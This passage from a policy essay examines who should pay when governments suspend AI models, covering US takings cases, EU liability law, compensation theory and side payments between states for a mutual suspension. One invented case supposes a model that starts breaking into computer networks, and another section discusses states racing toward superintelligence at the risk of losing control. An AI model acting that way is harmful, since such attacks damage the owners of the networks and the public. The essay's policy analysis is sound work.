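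The company lost, and in 1988 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for such claims, agreed that the government owed it nothing. According to the winning side's brief, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1988), the judges held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public. They also held that the company had built the plant under a law that required a license and required the regulator to consider national security before granting one. Officials had encouraged the project but had never guaranteed that the plant could open.

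The point about danger would cover most AI suspensions, since governments are likely to order them for safety. It may be weaker now than it was in 1988, because in 1992 the Supreme Court held, in a case about beachfront land, that when a rule leaves land with no economic use, a legislature can't avoid paying just by declaring the use harmful. The point about licensing is safer for the government, because it depends on what the owner knew when it invested.

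The courts went further with imported guns. In March 1989 the government halted imports of more than 110,000 semiautomatic rifles until it could decide whether they were suitable for sport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bars Import of Assault Guns*, but the firearms agency later revoked the import permits for good. One importer claimed compensation over four of its permits, according to the U.S. Claims Court's *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1992). The Federal Circuit rejected the claim in *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993) because a business gains no enforceable right against the government when it voluntarily enters a field that is under "pervasive government control" from the start. Other importers lost a similar case in the Federal Circuit, *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996). The judges found no law that made a permit irrevocable once granted,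 according to the trade magazine Small Arms Review.

Anthropic needed no license to offer Fable 5 inside the United States, so the model is not much like the rifles there. Selling access abroad is closer to the rifle case, though it is disputed whether remote use counts as an export. If Congress began licensing large models, anyone who trained one afterwards would be in the same position as Barnwell's owners. A provider with a model already on sale could still argue that the rules had changed after it spent the money.

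A licensing law could also settle the question. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, argues that the government must define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. If every license stated that officials could suspend the model without payment, a provider that accepted one would have little basis for claiming compensation. It might instead challenge the condition. Musser notes that some scholars think the government is not allowed to make companies give up property rights in their information in exchange for a license, and a provider could try the same argument about compensation.

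### Customers and suppliers

The case closest to a deployer's also arose from Barnwell. NL Industries had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to the plant, and the fleet became useless when the plant could not open. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit held that losing a customer because of a government decision is not a taking. NL's claim had all the problems of Allied-General's, and also faced the problem that the government had acted against a different company.

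The judges relied on *Omnia* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel at a good price, but during the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court accepted that a contract is property but found that the government had taken only the steel, not the contract, even though this made the contract impossible to carry out.

A deployer such as the translation agency, which lost $45,000, is in almost exactly Omnia's position. Its property is a contract that lets the provider suspend the service when the law requires it, so the agency never had a right to uninterrupted access. Its loss isn't total, because it still has its staff, its clients and perhaps another model. Under *Penn Central* it could argue that $45,000 is a large part of a small firm's annual income, which may well be true. But a court would probably not reach that argument, because the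 government acted against the provider, not the agency.

A data center owner whose tenant stops paying after a suspension has the same problem as NL Industries. The owner would have a stronger claim to compensation if the order named its building and barred it from running the chips for anyone.

A promise from the government would help a company more than any of these arguments. If an agency agreed in writing to let a company keep using a model, or to cover its losses if the model was switched off, the company could sue on the agreement without having to prove a taking. NL had also claimed that officials broke an implied contract with it, and that claim went back to the lower court for a separate decision.

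### The European Union

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act does not provide for payment to the provider or to anyone who depends on the model.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair compensation when the authorities take someone's property, but it lets the law regulate how owners use their property as far as the general interest requires. A suspension normally counts as regulation of use, because the provider still owns its model. Judges then ask whether the restriction is proportionate. Offering compensation can help a government show that it is, but the owner has no automatic right to compensation.

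A provider that considers an order unlawful can ask the EU's courts to annul it, and can claim damages if the Commission seriously broke a rule meant to protect the provider. Losses from lawful acts are much harder to recover. The leading case is *FIAMM* (2008). The United States had retaliated against the EU's rules on banana imports by putting 100% duties on various unrelated European goods, including industrial batteries made by FIAMM, an Italian company, and spectacle cases made by Fedon, another claimant. Both companies lost American sales and asked the EU to compensate them.

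The Court of Justice refused, holding that EU law recognized no liability for lawful conduct by the EU's legislature. It left open a narrow exception for laws that damage property rights disproportionately, perhaps because they include no compensation. That did not help the two companies, because they had lost market share, which the Court regarded as a momentary position and not as property. AI providers and deployers would be refused for the same reason if they claimed for customers who left during a suspension.

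*FIAMM* was about legislation, whereas a Commission order against one model would be an administrative decision, so a claimant could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. Under earlier judgments, it would probably still have to show damage that went beyond the ordinary risks of its business and fell on it much more heavily than on others. A company that had built its only product on the suspended model might be able to show this. In a general halt, thousands of businesses would suffer similar losses, so hardly any could claim to be a special case. National constitutions and investment treaties sometimes offer owners more, as in the case of Germany's nuclear plant operators.

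### Deciding on payment in advance

Legislatures can promise more compensation than a constitution requires. The American law on nuclear power requires compensation when the regulator occupies or operates a private plant, as the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged in the Barnwell case, but this did not help the company in that case because nobody had occupied its plant. In the First World War, Congress guaranteed the earnings of the railroads that the government took over. One of the justices in the Pewee case explained that Congress did this because nobody can know the rental value of a working railroad for an uncertain period. An AI service that changes every few months would be at least as hard to value.

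Musser recommends that laws requiring disclosure from AI companies also give them a way to claim compensation outside the courts. In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court approved a scheme that required pesticide companies to go through arbitration before suing. The Massachusetts tobacco law, which offered no compensation, was struck down. A law on suspensions could offer a similar route, which would at least let a provider discuss the amount of compensation without first having to prove a taking.

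Without such a law, an owner has to sue or persuade a later legislature to pay. The deadline for suing the federal government is six years, which a court in the gold mining cases counted from the day the order ended. By that count, Anthropic could sue over the June order until mid-2032.

The gold miners sought compensation from both Congress and the courts. Supporters in Congress introduced the first compensation bill in 1945 and another in 1949, but neither came to a vote. In 1952 Congress agreed only to waive the deadline for the owners to sue. They won in the lower court but lost in the Supreme Court in June 1958, almost sixteen years after their mines had closed.

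## Who ought to bear the cost?

The Supreme Court left the gold miners to bear their own losses, but Congress could still have chosen to pay them. In *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, Michelman (1967) argued that legislatures had neglected this choice by leaving it to judges. Whether to compensate such losses is a question of both fairness and economics, and people who have thought hard about it disagree.

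An invented case helps compare their answers. A model made by a company called Alder starts breaking into computer networks. The government doesn't know whether other large models could do the same, so it halts all of them for three months. Alder and its rival Birch each lose $5 billion, though Birch's model turns out to be safe. A hospital that used one of the two models to draft medical notes spends $2 million on temporary staff.

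### The party that creates the danger pays

The argument for this principle assumes that a company may not impose the risks of its business on people who haven't agreed to them. A halt that ends such a risk takes from the company only something it had no right to, so nobody owes it compensation. Other people's losses from the halt result from the danger, so the company should cover those too.

Michelman illustrates the first part with a brickworks that opens in a pleasant residential neighborhood. The owner has taken some of the neighbors' comfort for himself, and closing the works returns it to them. The state owes him no more compensation than it owes a thief who has to return stolen goods.

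On this principle, Alder gets nothing for its $5 billion loss and owes Birch $5 billion and the hospital $2 million. The hospital's claim is equally good whichever model it used. But a company that would owe so much has a strong reason to hide early signs of danger, and it might go bankrupt before paying.

The principle is also hard on a company that did nothing wrong. In a 1915 case, a brickyard stood far from any other building until the city expanded to reach it. The city then ordered the owner to stop making bricks and paid him nothing, though the order cut the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000. Michelman counts this among the most offensive refusals to compensate, because the brickmaker had harmed nobody when he started.

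Whether Alder resembles the brickmaker depends on when its model became dangerous. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, separates hazards that were always present from those that later events create. If a product was harmful from the first sale, he would make the producer liable even for harm done before anyone knew, because producers who expect this have a reason to look for hazards. If a product does harm only because it interferes with a technology invented later, he would not hold the producer liable for the earlier years. Alder has a much better excuse if its model became able to break into networks only when someone else published a new hacking tool than if it could do so from the day of its release.

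### Those made safer pay

A halt protects many people, but a few bear most of the losses. Michelman points out that compensation from public funds spreads such losses among the people whose benefit is supposed to justify the measure. Split among 100 million taxpayers, Birch's $5 billion comes to $50 each. Birch and the hospital both have good claims to compensation, because they gave up something harmless for everyone else's safety.

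Taken literally, though, the principle that beneficiaries should pay would also require taxpayers to pay Alder, since they are safer with its model off. To avoid this, the principle's supporters have to distinguish ending a harm from providing a benefit, which means relying partly on the principle that whoever creates the danger should pay.

Kaplow objects that it is often hard to work out a fair share from theories of fair burdens. In Birch's case, customers might have abandoned every AI company if Alder's model had caused a disaster. The halt therefore protected Birch too, so Birch should arguably bear part of its own loss, but nobody can say exactly how much. The hospital is also safer when fewer AI systems are breaking into networks.

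### Those most able to bear it pay

A $2 million loss could close a ward in a small hospital but would barely affect a large AI company. If the aim is to reduce hardship, the money should come from whoever would be harmed least by losing it.

There is also an efficiency argument for leaving losses with large companies. Kaplow notes that a company with many investors can bear risk at little cost. Someone with 1% of their savings in Birch loses only 0.1% of those savings if the shares fall by 10%. The hospital can't divide its loss among investors.

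On this principle, Alder and Birch bear their own losses and perhaps contribute to the hospital's, unless the hospital belongs to a wealthy chain. But wealth has nothing to do with who caused the halt, so a struggling startup with a dangerous model would have a better claim to compensation than Birch. Kaplow thinks governments should generally reduce inequality through income tax and benefits rather than through other policies.

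### Those who could foresee the halt bear their own loss

People who know about a risk and go ahead anyway have accepted it, often in return for a lower price. Michelman imagines someone who buys scenic land beside a highway while the public is debating a ban on building there, so the price already reflects the possible ban. If the ban comes, the buyer has no more right to a refund than the holder of a losing sweepstakes ticket. *Ex Ante/Ex Post* treats losses from legal change as one case of a larger question, whether governments should rescue people from risky choices that turn out badly.

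Alder has the weakest claim to compensation because it knew its model best. Birch could not control what Alder did, but since June 2026 any AI company has been able to foresee a government halt, and investors can pay less for its shares to account for that risk. The hospital's position is less clear, because it may have known that a halt was possible but got no discount on its subscription for taking the risk.

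A government could also abuse this principle by issuing warnings just to avoid paying compensation later. Michelman describes an official who spends ten years reminding builders about a planned highway so that they leave the land empty and it will be cheap to buy. An AI regulator could similarly announce every year that it might suspend any model. Michelman would count a warning only if it is clear, covers a narrow class of property and matches what officials actually do. A warning that covered all land might discourage people from building anything.

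### Why economists worry about paying

*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) argued that the risk of a change in the law is much like any other business risk. People who expect the government to pay for flood damage build too much on flood plains. Similarly, investors who expect compensation when the rules change will ignore the risk of a change.

Suppose a data center costs $100 million to build, and there is a 25% chance that the government will halt the models it was built for. It will earn $20 million if that happens and $120 million if it can run throughout its life. Its expected earnings are 0.75 × $120 million + 0.25 × $20 million = $95 million, so investors should not build it. If the government promises to make up the $100 million lost in a halt, investors will receive $120 million either way and will go ahead. They gain $20 million, taxpayers lose $25 million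 on average, and society is $5 million worse off. Even a promise to cover half the loss would raise investors' expected earnings to $107.5 million, which is enough for them to build.

*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) reached a similar result. If the government's decision to take land doesn't depend on how owners use it, paying them nothing is efficient, while paying them in full is inefficient. *Uncompensated Takings* reports that prominent scholars have since argued against any duty to pay for taken property, because private insurance would distort owners' choices less and cost less to administer.

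Blume and colleagues found, however, that neither rule is generally efficient if owners can influence the decision by what they build. An AI provider that expects no payment has a reason to get more hospitals to depend on its model, because that makes the model harder to halt. Kaplow doubts that one landowner could do much to change a highway's route by building more, but there are only a few large AI providers, and one might well become too important to switch off.

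Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the overbuilding result with a model in which the payment rule has no effect on how much owners invest. But the landowners in his model authorize how much land the government acquires, and AI companies have no such say over a suspension. Evidence of what owners have done in practice is a better test, and the fishing buybacks discussed later provide some.

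Kaplow's argument assumes that the halt is justified and that people can protect themselves in the market. If officials halt safe models, fear of a halt discourages useful services, though even then it is better not to build equipment that will stand idle. Birch's shareholders can protect themselves by owning other companies, but the hospital would probably struggle to insure itself against a government halt. Kaplow accepts that people misjudge risks, and he suggests that compulsory insurance with properly priced premiums could sometimes do better than government payments. His case is therefore strong against compensating Alder and Birch, but weaker against compensating the hospital.

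He also wants gains treated like losses, though people discussing compensation tend to overlook gains. If the government halted only Alder, many of its customers would switch to Birch, and a government that compensates losers might consider taxing Birch's windfall. But the tax would reduce what Birch earns from having built a model that didn't need halting.

### The cost of not paying

The economic case for paying rests on what people do after they see others go unpaid. Michelman compares three quantities:

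- Efficiency gains are what the people who gain from a measure would pay to have it, minus what the losers would demand to accept it.
- Demoralization costs are the distress of unpaid losers and their sympathizers, plus the production lost when they, or onlookers who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.
- Settlement costs are the time and effort needed to settle the claims, including similar claims that others then bring. They exclude the compensation itself.

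The government should pay compensation for a suspension when settlement costs (the costs of settling claims) are lower than demoralization costs (the harm done by leaving losses uncompensated). If both exceed the suspension's efficiency gains, it should drop the suspension.

Suppose a halt has efficiency gains of $10 billion but harms 2,000 hospitals. Settling each hospital's claim costs $50,000, or $100 million in total. If hospitals left unpaid would give up AI tools worth $400 million to them, the government should compensate them. Now suppose that 50 million subscribers have each lost $10 and that checking a claim costs $30. Checking every claim would cost $1.5 billion, and grievances over $10 are unlikely to do that much damage, so the government should not compensate the subscribers.

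Nobody can measure demoralization this precisely. Michelman also needs to explain why a government order would discourage people more than an accident that costs them the same. He answers that people can tolerate random misfortune but remain anxious if a majority can choose to make them pay. He says existing practice seems to require this assumption, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

His practical guidance is easier to use. A claim to compensation is stronger when the loss is unusual, large and easy to measure, and when the measure's benefits are doubtful. It is weaker when many people carry similar burdens or when the losers had enough influence to win concessions. A precautionary halt on thin evidence therefore strengthens everyone's claim. Birch's claim is somewhat weaker because its competitors are in the same position and AI companies can lobby.

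Michelman also offers a test of fairness based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. A refusal to pay is fair if the claimant should be able to see it as part of a consistent practice that exposes people like them to less risk in the long run than consistently paying would. A hospital might accept that a government that had to settle every small claim could not afford to stop a dangerous model. It would find it much harder to accept a rule against ever compensating serious losses.

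### Suspending too readily or too late

A government that doesn't have to pay may also suspend AI systems too readily. Economists call this fiscal illusion, because officials treat a cost as zero when it falls outside their budget. Blume and colleagues accept that extra compensation may be needed to correct it.

The halt costs Alder and Birch $10 billion between them. The government should order it if it removes a 2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected benefit is $20 billion, but not if it removes only a 0.5% chance, because the expected benefit is then $5 billion. A regulator that pays none of this cost might order the halt in both cases.

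But a regulator also gets little credit for a disaster that never happens. If it has to pay $10 billion from its own budget, it might wait until the chance of disaster reaches 5%, and by then the model may have done the damage. Kaplow makes the general point that governments don't ordinarily receive the benefits of their actions, so making them pay all the costs could push them toward doing nothing.

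Compensation could make officials either quicker or slower to suspend AI systems. Companies facing large losses organize better than millions of people who each gain a little safety, so officials may already hesitate too long. Compensation might reduce the companies' opposition and lead officials to act sooner. The evidence on such effects is limited. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, who found that US federal highway money tended to shift toward states that required less compensation. This suggests that having to pay discourages governments from acting, but building roads is not much like stopping a dangerous AI system.

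Suspending an AI system too late is probably worse than suspending it unnecessarily, because a government can lift a suspension but may not be able to undo a disaster. This is a reason to pay any compensation from general taxation rather than the regulator's budget. The drawback is that the cost would then hardly affect the regulator.

### When reliance deserves protection

People who lose from a halt often say that they relied on the service continuing. Kaplow finds this argument circular. Whether people expect payment depends on whether governments normally pay, so the expectation can't show whether governments should pay. A claim based on reliance needs some further justification.

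Public encouragement is one reason for the state to bear some of the cost. Kaplow notes that regulators may have led American power companies to build inefficient plants, although companies that expected to bear the losses would have resisted more strongly. A public hospital can't resist much when its health ministry tells it to adopt AI. Tran argues in *Who Foots the Bill?* that a state which actively supervises AI trials shares responsibility for any harm they cause. Tran is writing about injuries from testing, but similar reasoning would apply to a ministry that pushed hospitals to depend on a model and then halted it. The courts gave Barnwell's owners nothing for the encouragement they had received, but a legislature can choose to compensate firms or users in that position.

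Lack of warning also strengthens a claim to compensation. Even if the brickmaker should at some point have foreseen that the city would expand, Michelman would hold that against him only for money he invested afterwards. Likewise, a hospital that rebuilt its records system around an AI model before any clear warning has a better claim than one that did so later.

The third reason is that the user had no alternative. A hospital that could have kept a manual procedure but dropped it to save money is partly responsible for its loss. Kaplow compares this to accident law, where full compensation can leave victims with no reason to be careful, so some rules deny payment to careless victims. A government could pay only hospitals that had kept a reasonable backup, though judging thousands of backups would be expensive and officials would make mistakes. It should at least not limit payment to losses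 that hospitals failed to insure or prevent, since that rewards those that did neither.

Protection could also take the form of an exemption. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* argues that the law should be more stable because people have already spent money complying with it, and that existing activities should sometimes be exempt from new rules. Exempting a dangerous model would let it keep running, so compensation is better here. Quigley (2023), in *NIMBYism and Legitimate Expectations*, suggests that paying residents who oppose new building nearby can recognize their expectations while limiting the force of those expectations. A hospital could likewise be paid for its loss without gaining a veto over the halt.

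### Workers and users before shareholders

Governments that close coal mines and power stations also have to decide which of those who lose out to help. *Who should get what when governments change the rules?* (Green, 2019) uses coal workers and coal companies as standard examples of those who lose from climate laws. *Transitional assistance policies for just, equitable and smooth low-carbon transitions* (Green and Gambhir, 2019) classifies such help by four strategies and five kinds of beneficiary.

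A common view in these debates is that workers and households should be compensated before shareholders. A shareholder can own a hundred companies, but most workers have one job, and a miner can't easily sell a house in a town whose mine has closed. Shareholders also received the profits in good years in return for taking the risk.

The same reasoning would put the hospital's patients and the translation agency's staff ahead of Birch's investors. Without that order of priority, the money may go to whoever lobbies best. Kaplow worries that only politically influential losers would get paid, and Green and Gambhir stress that governments must be able to manage vested interests.

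The comparison with coal is limited because a miner may need retraining, whereas someone sent home during a three-month halt mainly needs three months' wages. Paying the employer may be the quickest way to provide them. Some workers would gain from a halt, such as the temporary staff the hospital hired.

### Which claims survive

| Principle | Does Alder get paid? | Does Birch get paid? | Does the hospital get paid? |
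| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The creator of the danger pays | No, and it pays the others | Yes, by Alder | Yes, by Alder |
| Those made safer pay | No, unless ending a harm counts as a benefit | Yes, minus its share of the benefit | Yes, minus its share of the benefit |
| Those most able to bear it pay | No | No | Yes, unless it is wealthy |
| Those who could foresee the halt bear their own loss | No | Probably not | Yes, if it had no clear warning or discount |

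The hospital has the strongest claim to compensation. It also has fewer ways than shareholders to spread the risk, which weakens the economic argument against paying it. Its claim would fail mainly if it had ignored a clear warning or given up a fallback it could afford.

Alder's claim fails on almost any view. Alder's best chance is to show that later events it could neither foresee nor control made its model dangerous.

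Birch's claim to compensation depends on which principle is applied. People who care most about who caused the loss will want to compensate Birch, and people who care most about hardship or foresight won't. The government halted Birch's model because it couldn't tell whether the model was safe, so the facts may also take months to establish. If investigators had found the same flaw in the model, Birch would have been in Alder's position.

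People who agree that the hospital should be paid may still disagree about who should pay it. If Alder can't, the money would have to come from either the taxpayers or Birch, whose model was safe all along.

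## Could payments between states make a mutual suspension acceptable?

A legislature can make taxpayers or Birch pay the hospital whether or not they agree, but nobody can force a state to pay. If one of two governments discussing a joint halt expects to lose by it, the other can offer it a side payment. This can work if the two states together gain more from the halt than they lose. The payment does much less to stop either state from cheating afterwards.

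### A deal between two states

Suppose states A and B are considering a ten-month suspension of their most advanced AI systems. A mutual suspension is worth 100 to A in reduced danger and costs it 60 in lost business and services. B worries less about the danger and depends more on AI, so a mutual suspension is worth 60 to B and costs it 80. (The units could be billions of dollars.) If only one state suspends, most of the danger remains, so each state gets a quarter of the benefit it would get from a mutual suspension, and only the state that suspends bears a cost.

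| | A's result | B's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither suspends | 0 | 0 |
| Only A suspends | 25 − 60 = −35 | 15 |
| Only B suspends | 25 | 15 − 80 = −65 |
| Both suspend, no payment | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 − 80 = −20 |
| Both suspend, A pays B 30 | 40 − 30 = 10 | −20 + 30 = 10 |

Without a payment, B refuses a mutual suspension because it would lose 20. A won't suspend alone because that would leave it 35 worse off. So both states keep their systems running, even though a mutual suspension would bring benefits of 160 for costs of 140.

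A payment lets them share that gain of 20. Compared with no deal, B is better off if it receives more than 20, and A is better off if it pays less than 40, so any amount in between benefits both. The exact amount depends on how well each side bargains.

B needs a larger payment if A would stay suspended whatever B does, perhaps because A's parliament has already banned the systems. B can then gain 15 while keeping its own systems on, so it needs at least 35 to join. A government that has publicly decided to stop is therefore in a weaker bargaining position than one that will stop only if its rival does.

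### Why payment alone doesn't prevent cheating

Suppose the two states agree that A will pay B 30, and both suspend. A gets 10. If A stops paying while B's systems are still off, it gets 40, but only until B notices and resumes. A can foresee this, so it is tempted to stop paying and resume first, which gives it 25 while B is still suspended. If A pays the full 30 in advance, B can also cheat by keeping the money and resuming, which leaves B with 45 and A with a loss of 65.

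Changing the size of the payment doesn't solve this. A would have to end up with at least 25, and B with at least 15, for neither to gain by resuming while the other stays suspended. That adds up to 40, but the suspension produces only 20 to share.

The two states can do better by making suspension and payment conditional on each other. B stays suspended only while A pays and keeps its own systems off, and A does both only while B stays suspended. A state that cheats then gains briefly and loses the deal. Payment makes up for unequal costs, and these conditions deal with free-riding. (Nuclear freezes, discussed later, are an earlier attempt at such an exchange.)

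The timing of the payment also matters. Spread over ten months, it is 3 a month, and each state gains 1 a month. If A withholds a payment, it gains 4 that month but nothing afterwards, because B leaves. This would make A worse off with nine months left, but with three months left it would gain 4 instead of a total of 3. B, expecting not to be paid in month eight, would leave after month seven. That gives A a reason to stop paying earlier still, and the same reasoning can repeat for each earlier month until the deal fails at the start. A could prevent this by depositing the full 30 with a third party at the outset, on terms that give B the money if A resumes.

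A paid state also has more reason to cheat in secret. If B runs its systems while collecting A's money, it makes 4.5 a month. After three months it has 13.5, more than the 10 it would earn by honoring the whole deal. A should therefore be reluctant to pay unless it can find out within weeks whether B's systems are off.

### What economists learned from pollution treaties

Economists know this problem from pollution that crosses borders. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while its neighbors get much of the benefit.

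Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that coalitions that hold together by themselves tend to include only some countries. Members can use their gains to pay others to join, but this can enlarge the coalition only if some countries commit themselves. In the worked example, if A binds itself to stay suspended and to pay 35, B joins and has no reason to leave. But A keeps only 5, and would be better off resuming if it were not bound.

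Hoel and Schneider's *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement* (1997) showed that a country has less reason to commit itself to cutting pollution if it can be paid for the same cuts by holding out. Total pollution can even end up higher than if everyone had ruled out payments. Suppose a third state, C, would gain 5 by suspending on its own. If it learns that A pays reluctant states 30, it can gain 35 in total by acting reluctant until it is paid. A could offer the same money to states that have already suspended, but that would make the scheme much more expensive.

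In *International Cooperation for Sale*, Barrett (2001) found that side payments do little for cooperation between similar countries but can do a lot between very unequal ones. For example, two identical states might each get 100 from a mutual suspension at a cost of 80. Each ends up with 20 but could have 25 by resuming while the other stays suspended. If one pays the other 10, the receiver has 30 and prefers to stay, but the payer has 10 and even more reason to leave, so the payment shifts the temptation to resume onto the payer without removing it.

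This is discouraging for a deal between the United States and China, whose positions in AI are much more alike than those of A and B. Both have leading AI companies, and each might argue that it has more to lose. Payments seem more likely to help the two bring in other countries after they have agreed between themselves. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund also moved money between unequal countries.

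Harstad (2012) argued in *Buy Coal!* that a group of countries trying to reduce coal use should buy foreign deposits that are barely worth mining and leave them in the ground. If the group just burns less coal itself, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Deposits like these are cheap, and a country can't cheat by mining coal it has sold.

The AI equivalent of buying a coal deposit would be for state A to buy state B's chips. Coal deposits can't be manufactured, but B could sell A last year's chips and spend the money on better ones. The purchase would therefore work only alongside a limit on new chips. Like any buyback, it is also poorly suited to a temporary halt.

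### Advantages that money may not replace

In the example, every loss is a sum of money. A government that thinks AI will decide the next war may not think its loss can be measured in money.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not undergone peer review, model two rival states, one ahead of the other. Each chooses whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, or to pause. The choice depends on four things:

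- how far ahead the leader is
- how much the winner gains over the loser
- how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, compared with the value of winning safely
- how uncertain the states are about what building it would take

In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, the expected loss from that risk is 1.5 times the value of winning. A selfish state might then pause without any payment.

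With other values, both states may race, or both may be willing to pause but not trust each other to do so. The leader may also pause while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Roussel and colleagues let their states choose only between racing and pausing, with no option of payment. A payment would probably do little for two states that don't trust each other, since they need inspections more than money. A leader that pauses whatever happens is in the expensive position described above, where B can refuse to pause until it is paid 35. If both states prefer to race, the payment has to match what each hopes to win by racing.

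In the model, a smaller advantage for the winner also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The leading state could try to reduce that advantage by promising to share the benefits of any AI it builds later. This promise could replace part of a cash payment, but the trailing state would have to trust the leader to keep it after winning.

Strategic rivalry needn't make a deal impossible. Suppose B's generals value the chance to overtake A at 30. That raises B's cost to 110 and total costs to 170, which is more than the total benefits of 160. But A fears being overtaken, so stopping B may be worth an extra 30 to A. Total benefits are then 190, and a deal is possible if A pays B between 50 and 70. The deal could still fail if A doubts that B has really stopped and refuses to pay.

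Even a fair mutual suspension would leave one side behind. American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a figure cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), and that gap would stay roughly the same if both countries stopped. China might ask for American technology to close it, which is probably the form of payment the United States would least like to make.

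A could also pay less if B became more worried about the danger. If a mutual suspension were worth more than 80 to B, B would join without payment. If it were worth more than about 107, B would stay suspended even when it could resume without A responding. Roussel and colleagues think that states' fear of losing control is growing, though they accept that there is limited room for a moratorium at present. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to what military planners believe.

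### Sending money to a rival

State A's government would have to ask its taxpayers to fund a competitor, state B. They may refuse even if the deal makes them safer, and they may have a good reason to, since B can spend A's money on hospitals and use what it saves to buy missiles.

Suppose A loses 0.5 in security for every 1 it pays. Paying 20 then leaves A worse off by 30, and the most it would pay drops from 40 to about 27. If A loses 1 in security for every 1 it pays, no acceptable price remains. A payment that would be routine between allies can therefore be impossible between enemies, even when the suspension itself causes the same losses in both cases.

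A can pay in a form that is harder to turn into weapons, such as medical equipment, or pay B's hospitals directly through an international fund. Neither fully solves the problem, since B's government may cut its own spending on those hospitals and use the savings for weapons. B may also dislike being seen to sell its AI policy, so it might accept a lower tariff more readily than a cash payment of the same value.

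### Inflated claims of cost

B knows its own costs better than A does, and it gets more money if A thinks they are high. Even honest estimates can vary widely, as the threefold range for Anthropic's daily loss showed.

Suppose A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be 65 or 95. B needs a payment of a little over 5 in the first case and a little over 35 in the second. If A offers 6, B accepts half the time, and A gains 34 when it does, or 17 on average. If A offers 36, B always accepts, but A gains only 4. A therefore does better on average by offering 6, but the talks then fail half the time, even though a payment of 36 would have left both states better off.

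A can ask for evidence, such as audited accounts or electricity bills. It can also pay a fixed amount for each chip that B switches off, which leaves less to argue about but rewards B for buying extra chips before the deal. A also has a reason to mislead B. But if A pretends that the suspension is worth only 70 to it, it will seem unable to afford more than 10, and B may reject a deal that A could easily have paid for.

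### Outsiders who gain

A third state that keeps its AI running can take the customers that A and B lose. Its systems may also be dangerous, which would make the suspension less beneficial. If they reduce the total benefit by an eighth, from 160 to 140, the benefit only equals the cost of the suspension, and no payment from A can leave both states better off.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In a post on countries that stay out, MIRI also writes that companies in a country considering joining will lobby against it if foreign competitors can ignore the rules. Few people know how to build the most advanced AI, so a country outside the agreement gains a lot if even a handful of them move there. MIRI adds that small countries may put off joining because monitoring others is expensive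 for them.

The post recommends both rewards and penalties. Countries that join would get technical help, access to the members' computing clusters for socially useful work, and a contribution from richer members towards their costs. Countries that stay out would face bans on their AI services and lose access to new chips.

Cutting off an outsider's chip supply could be powerful because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to etch them. But the outsider's existing chips would stay useful until they wore out or became obsolete. That delay matters little in a halt lasting decades, which is what MIRI has in mind. In a ten-month suspension, a ban on the outsider's AI services would hurt the outsider much sooner.

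### Payment in kind

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI describe three kinds of benefit that a leading AI country could offer others. It could share the resources needed to build AI, such as computing power, data and skilled staff. It could also give access to finished systems, or share the proceeds through cash, company shares or a global development fund. They suggest that leading countries could encourage cooperation by making these benefits depend on following safety rules, with loss of access as the penalty for breaking them.

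Payment in kind can make a deal easier if it is worth more to the receiver than it costs the giver. Suppose A pays B with spare computing capacity that costs A 10 to provide and is worth 30 to B. A ends up with 30 and B with 10, for a total of 40, twice the total when A paid in cash.

Each kind of gift has a drawback during a suspension. Access to A's models works well as a conditional gift because A can cut it off the day B breaks the deal. But if the best models are all switched off, A can offer only older ones or a promise of access later. Chips are useful straight away, but A can't easily get them back, and B could use them to run the systems it has agreed to suspend. A could instead keep the chips in a supervised data center and let B use them remotely. Shares in A's AI companies would lose some of their value during the suspension, but they would give B a stake in A's success and so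 make it less worried about falling behind.

Dennis and colleagues also raise objections to sharing benefits in general, two of which matter here. The first is that markets may spread the benefits of AI anyway. People in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so a promise of ordinary access is worth little to a government whose citizens can buy it. The second is that powerful countries could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones. After the Fable 5 order, any government offered access to American models in return for a suspension has good reason to ask what happens if Washington changes its mind.

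Sharing may also spread dangerous capabilities, which would defeat the purpose of a suspension. A joint laboratory could reduce that risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals, several of which would allow only a shared international institution to build the most powerful models. A place in such a laboratory would give B some of the knowledge it wants without a program of its own.

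### What the treaty proposals offer

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. It would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Existing models could stay in use, so most customers would lose far less than in a suspension. The losses would fall mainly on the companies developing new models and their investors.

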